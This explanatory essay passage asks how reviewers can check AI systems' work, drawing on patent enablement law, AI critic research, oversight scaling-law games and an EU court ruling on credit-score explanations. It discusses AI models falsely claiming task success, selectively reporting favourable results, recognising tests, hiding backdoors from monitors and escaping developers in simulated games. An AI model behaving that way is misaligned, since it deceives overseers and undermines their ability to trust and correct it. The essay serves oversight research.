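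The reviewer can rerun much of the work. Recounting the grades takes seconds and would catch an invented total. Running the trained model on the tasks again takes longer. If the true rate of false claims is 2%, a new run should produce between 10 and 30 false claims about 98% of the time. With enough computing power, the reviewer could also repeat the training from the start to see whether the technique works more than once.

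None of this tests the grader, which could have missed false claims that the trained model words more cleverly. The reviewer can spot-check the grader by drawing 30 of the 980 transcripts it marked as honest and comparing what the model claimed with what it did.

| True rate of false claims after training | Wrong grades among the 980 | Chance that 30 checks find none |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no improvement) | 180 | 0.2% |
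| 10% | 80 | 7% |
| 5% | 30 | 39% |

If the reviewer recognises every false claim they read, 30 clean checks are strong evidence that the technique did something but weak evidence that the rate is as low as 2%. The reviewer can also search the training data for copies of the test tasks, and look for file names or instructions that would identify the task as a test. If they find any, they can change them and rerun the tests.

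The reviewer has to take other parts of the report on trust. Unless the AI system kept a log of every run, the reviewer can't know whether it tried 40 techniques and reported only the one that scored best by chance. They also can't tell whether the model became more honest or just learned to recognise this kind of task, because it would give the same answers in both cases. New tasks written by someone else would help a little, but the model might recognise those as well. Nor can the reviewer confirm that a model that is honest about failed test tasks will be honest when doing important work that nobody is checking.

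The rerun and the spot-checks would support the narrower claim that this training greatly reduced false claims of success on tasks like these. The system's conclusion, that the technique makes models honest about their work, depends on the written argument. The reviewer can check whether that argument includes the other explanations and evidence against them, but must still make a fuzzy judgement about how convincing the evidence is. If nine more reports reach the same conclusion, the reviewer should find out whether they used the same grader before counting each as separate evidence for it.

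## Should the reviewer be assumed to have AI help?

With an AI model's help, the reviewer of the safety report could also have written new test tasks and regraded every transcript. How much an author has to supply therefore depends on which tools the standard assumes the reviewer has. Patent lawyers have already started arguing about this.

### A skilled person with AlphaFold

Amgen lost its antibody patents in 2023, after its own expert had said that nobody could yet translate an antibody's sequence into a three-dimensional structure. About a year later, Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules. Bargmann and Bohrer (2025) argue in *AlphaFold 3, AI, Antibody Patents, the Future of Broad Pharmaceutical Patent Claims* that AI can overcome the enablement problem that now limits antibody patents.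 According to the summary in IPWatchdog's *Is AI the Answer for Meeting Patent Enablement Requirements?*, they argue that such tools can predict many variants from one known sequence, so a skilled person no longer needs undue experimentation to find them.

The argument fits the Wands factors, since AI raises the skill of practitioners and makes the field more predictable. It also fits the general principle, described by Lemley and Sherkow in *The Antibody Patent Paradox* (2023), that the more a skilled person knows, the less a patent has to show. But they point out that courts allowed broad antibody patents when scientists knew little about antibodies and became stricter as knowledge grew. This shift is easier to understand given that scientists also learned how varied the antibodies for a single target can be, and so how little a few examples reveal about the rest.

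The law firm Venable's briefing *AI and Enablement After Amgen v. Sanofi* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, neither the courts nor the Patent Office had settled whether AI can support enablement. Using AI could also count against an inventor who relied on a private model and left out its data and methods, because a challenger can argue that only people with a similar model could reproduce the invention. In *Amgen*, the Supreme Court regarded the company's two methods for finding more antibodies as little more than research assignments. IPWatchdog raises the question of whether a very fast AI search would be any different, and suggests that inventors do the search before filing and list what it finds. That seems right for AI reasoning too, so an author who has an AI tool should give the reviewer its results rather than tell the reviewer to use one.

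Amgen can't use AlphaFold 3 to defend its patents, because courts judge a disclosure as of its filing date. Someone reviewing a proof has less reason to exclude later tools, since they mainly want the right verdict. They should use the best tools available and review the proof again when better ones appear.

### Predictions and tested results

In a 2025 article in a New York University law journal, Lee imagines a patent that lists 26 antibodies the inventors have made and tested, along with 300 more that a simulation predicts will work. Lee thinks this patent would probably satisfy *Amgen*, then asks about a claim to 10,000 antibodies based on simulation with 99.9% confidence.

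If the simulation were right 99.9% of the time, about 10 of the 10,000 would fail, and a court might well tolerate that. But somebody has to measure its accuracy by making and testing a sample of the antibodies, because a program's confidence in its predictions may not match how often they are right. Lee cites figures for AlphaFold 2, the previous version, which had predicted more than 214 million protein structures by 2022. About 35% counted as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many uses. An antibody may also fail to help a patient even if its predicted structure is correct.

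Companies that design drugs with AI already seem to report fewer tests in their patents. Freilich and Rai compared 77 of these patents with similar ones from other companies, and found that only 23% of the AI companies' patents included experiments in living animals, compared with 47% of the others. *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025), from the intellectual property blog IPKat, discusses their study and replies that patent law doesn't require such experiments, and that a simulation or a test on human cells can be more persuasive than a test on a mouse that lacks key features of the human disease. This is a fair defence of the patents, but anyone who wants to know whether a drug works still needs the missing tests, and IPKat agrees that a company thinking of licensing the drug may ask for them.

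### When the assistant could do the author's job

An inventor might name a protein in a patent application and write only that an antibody blocking it would treat a certain disease. If a skilled person's AI tools could design the antibody from that sentence, the disclosure would be enabling, although the inventor had taught the reader almost nothing. A powerful enough assistant would make nearly any disclosure enabling. Lee warns that AI could trivialise enablement in this way and let inventors "tie up too much in return for too little".

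Patent law also doesn't protect obvious inventions, which might limit the damage. A reader who commented on IPWatchdog's article argued that if an idea and an AI tool are enough to enable an invention, they are also enough to make it obvious. Another reader objected that lawyers can't prove obviousness just by pointing out that an AI model produced the answer.

This worry matters less when nobody is granting a monopoly. For example, a computer can check that 8,053 is prime by doing 24 divisions in far less than a second. The computer has then done the author's job, but the reader loses nothing, because a computer that divides correctly can be relied on for this task. Relying on the assistant becomes a problem when it is about as likely to be wrong as the author.

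Suppose an AI system writes a 200-page argument that a new chemical plant is safe, and the reviewer asks a second, equally capable model to look for errors. The second model finds none. The reviewer now has to decide whether to trust it, which is hardly easier than deciding whether to trust the first. A third model could check the second, but then the reviewer would have to decide whether to trust the third.

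The reviewer can escape this regress when the assistant supplies something they can check. If an argument claims that every number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 24, the assistant might offer the counterexample 12, which the reviewer can confirm without trusting the assistant. The reviewer can also check a contradiction the assistant finds between two pages of the safety argument, or use Lean to check a formal proof it writes of one of the argument's calculations. But if the assistant reports only that it found no errors, the reviewer has nothing to check. AI help is therefore much better at giving a reviewer grounds to reject bad work than grounds to accept good work.

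Questioning the author directly is a weak substitute. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, first alone and then after questioning a language model whose original answers were 75% accurate. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the model's original answers, so they were not a useful check on it.

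The same paper reanalyses an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people assisted by a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. The gain may have come largely from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

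### Critics that miss the same mistakes

A reviewer who can't confirm an AI assistant's verdict can still use it as evidence if they know how often the assistant misses errors and whether it misses the same ones as other checkers. Suppose an AI system submits 100 proofs, 20 of them wrong. An assistant that catches 80% of errors and never rejects a correct proof will find 16 of the 20 and leave 4 among the 84 it accepts. A second assistant with the same error rates will find about 3 of those 4 if its mistakes are independent of the first's, but none if it misses the same errors. In the latter case the two assistants will agree on every proof, and a reviewer who sees only their verdicts might take that agreement as confirmation.

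A second AI critic may miss the same errors as the first, even if it comes from another company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them on this measure, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. To find out whether a second critic adds anything, a reviewer would have to test it on errors the first is known to have missed.

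An AI critic can be useful even when it is closely related to the model whose work it checks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in the code and to rate the criticisms, then trained the critic to write criticisms that would earn high ratings. It caught many more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

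The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. When people edited its criticisms, the teams caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Human judgement helped here because a programmer can often check a reported bug by running the code.

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its criticism agreed that the problem was serious 24% of the time. When a second person rated answers from the "flawless" set without a criticism, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and its criticism may have swayed the reader. The result is still good evidence that the critic found faults people had overlooked.

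ChatGPT and the critic started from the same partly trained model, so shared origins don't prevent a critic from finding errors. But the tests on code couldn't show which errors both models miss, because people had planted the bugs in one set of programs and had already found those in the other. A bug that ChatGPT, the critic and the human reviewers all overlooked would not have been among them.

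### How oversight changes with the capability gap

A critic that works today may fail against a stronger author. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly this happens by having language models play four games:

- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and picks the right side.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
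- In Backdoor Code, a monitor looks for a fault that an attacker has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping its developer.

They gave each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for its skill on each side of each game. A player with a 400-point lead should win ten times out of eleven. They then compared these ratings with a rough measure of general ability, the models' scores on the public ranking Chatbot Arena.

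Engels and colleagues also studied closing a large gap between reviewer and model in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. This method uses the regress of assistants deliberately, and it works only if every stage succeeds. Suppose the overseer has the easier side of a game, which gives it a 400-point advantage, but the model it oversees is 400 points stronger in general ability. If skill at the game rises in step with general ability, the two are evenly matched and the overseer succeeds 50% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds about 76% of the time, so both succeed about 58% of the time. With four stages of 100 points, each succeeds about 85% of the time, but the chance that all four succeed falls to 52%.

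The researchers applied the same method to their own games, choosing the best number of stages for each.

| Game | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely better than chance, since the judge chooses between two sides. But these figures are estimates from lines fitted to the ratings, and some are probably too pessimistic. In the code games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest monitors. However, the researchers had only told the models to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do it better.

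The differences between games are more informative than the percentages. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, so better tools for the judge should help. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than monitors, but mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a working backdoor, not because their backdoors were harder to spot. A standard that assumes AI help should therefore rely on tests of the kind of work under review, with authors about as capable as those the reviewer will face.

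### An explanation for someone with no expertise

Some people have to respond to an AI system's output without expertise or any special tools. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such a case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. EU data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a court in Vienna asked the CJEU what that includes.

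An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the company should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her verify this information, the expert said, the company should also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. This would be close to an enabling disclosure, from which a skilled reader could recompute the score.

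The CJEU instead requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that lets the customer understand and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company can't use the complexity of the process as an excuse. Presumably it also couldn't tell the customer to have a chatbot explain the formula, though the court didn't discuss this.

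The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if the company told her that she would have passed with two more years at her current address, she could correct a mistake in her records or argue that the rule is unfair. She still couldn't tell whether the score predicts who will pay their bills. The judgment gives her grounds to object, but a reviewer needs more than that to approve the system.

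She also couldn't easily tell whether the explanation was true. The information she received had described her credit as very good, while the assessment behind the refusal rated it inadequate. The Vienna court feared that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give false ones. The CJEU replied that the company would have to explain any difference between the two results, but it didn't adopt the expert's list as a minimum. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. This lets someone with more power and expertise than the customer examine material the customer can't see.

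### Choosing the reviewer

Testing reviewers without tools they will have on the job would be odd. A standard can reasonably assume AI help if it names the tools and counts only the help reviewers actually use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight, which includes its monitoring tools, from the oversight it achieves. A company may have excellent tools but leave them unused to save time or money. Automation can also increase the amount of oversight needed, so reviewers with better tools may still fall behind.

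The standard must also specify which reviewers are given AI help. Suppose an AI system recommends closing a road bridge because a crack in one of its girders will soon reach a dangerous length.

Under patent law's standard, the reviewer would be a practitioner of ordinary skill, here an ordinary structural engineer. An author can write for such a reader without knowing who will review the report. But to measure how well such a reader checks it, researchers would have to recruit real engineers and decide which of them are ordinary. Some new fields may have hardly any ordinary practitioners to recruit. The standard would also change as the profession adopted new tools. If most engineers came to rely on the same AI model, testing an ordinary engineer would largely mean testing that model.

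The city official who must decide whether to close the bridge is a more realistic reviewer. Researchers can test officials with the time and advice they would have in practice, and find out whether the report contains what they need to decide, such as how soon the crack becomes dangerous and which measurement would change the recommendation. However, officials differ, so the same report could pass in one city and fail in another. An official may also be easy to persuade. The CJEU's kind of explanation would help officials ask why the system expects the crack to grow so quickly, but it wouldn't enable them to judge the answer.

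A fixed weaker model is the easiest reviewer to measure. Researchers could work out its error rates from thousands of sound and flawed bridge reports. It doesn't tire or change, so results from different years are comparable. But Carro and colleagues' debate experiments suggest that its verdicts may not carry over to people. Its old error rates will also no longer apply once developers train their systems against it. Researchers would need to keep testing it with errors from the newest systems, and to check now and then whether engineers reach the same verdicts.
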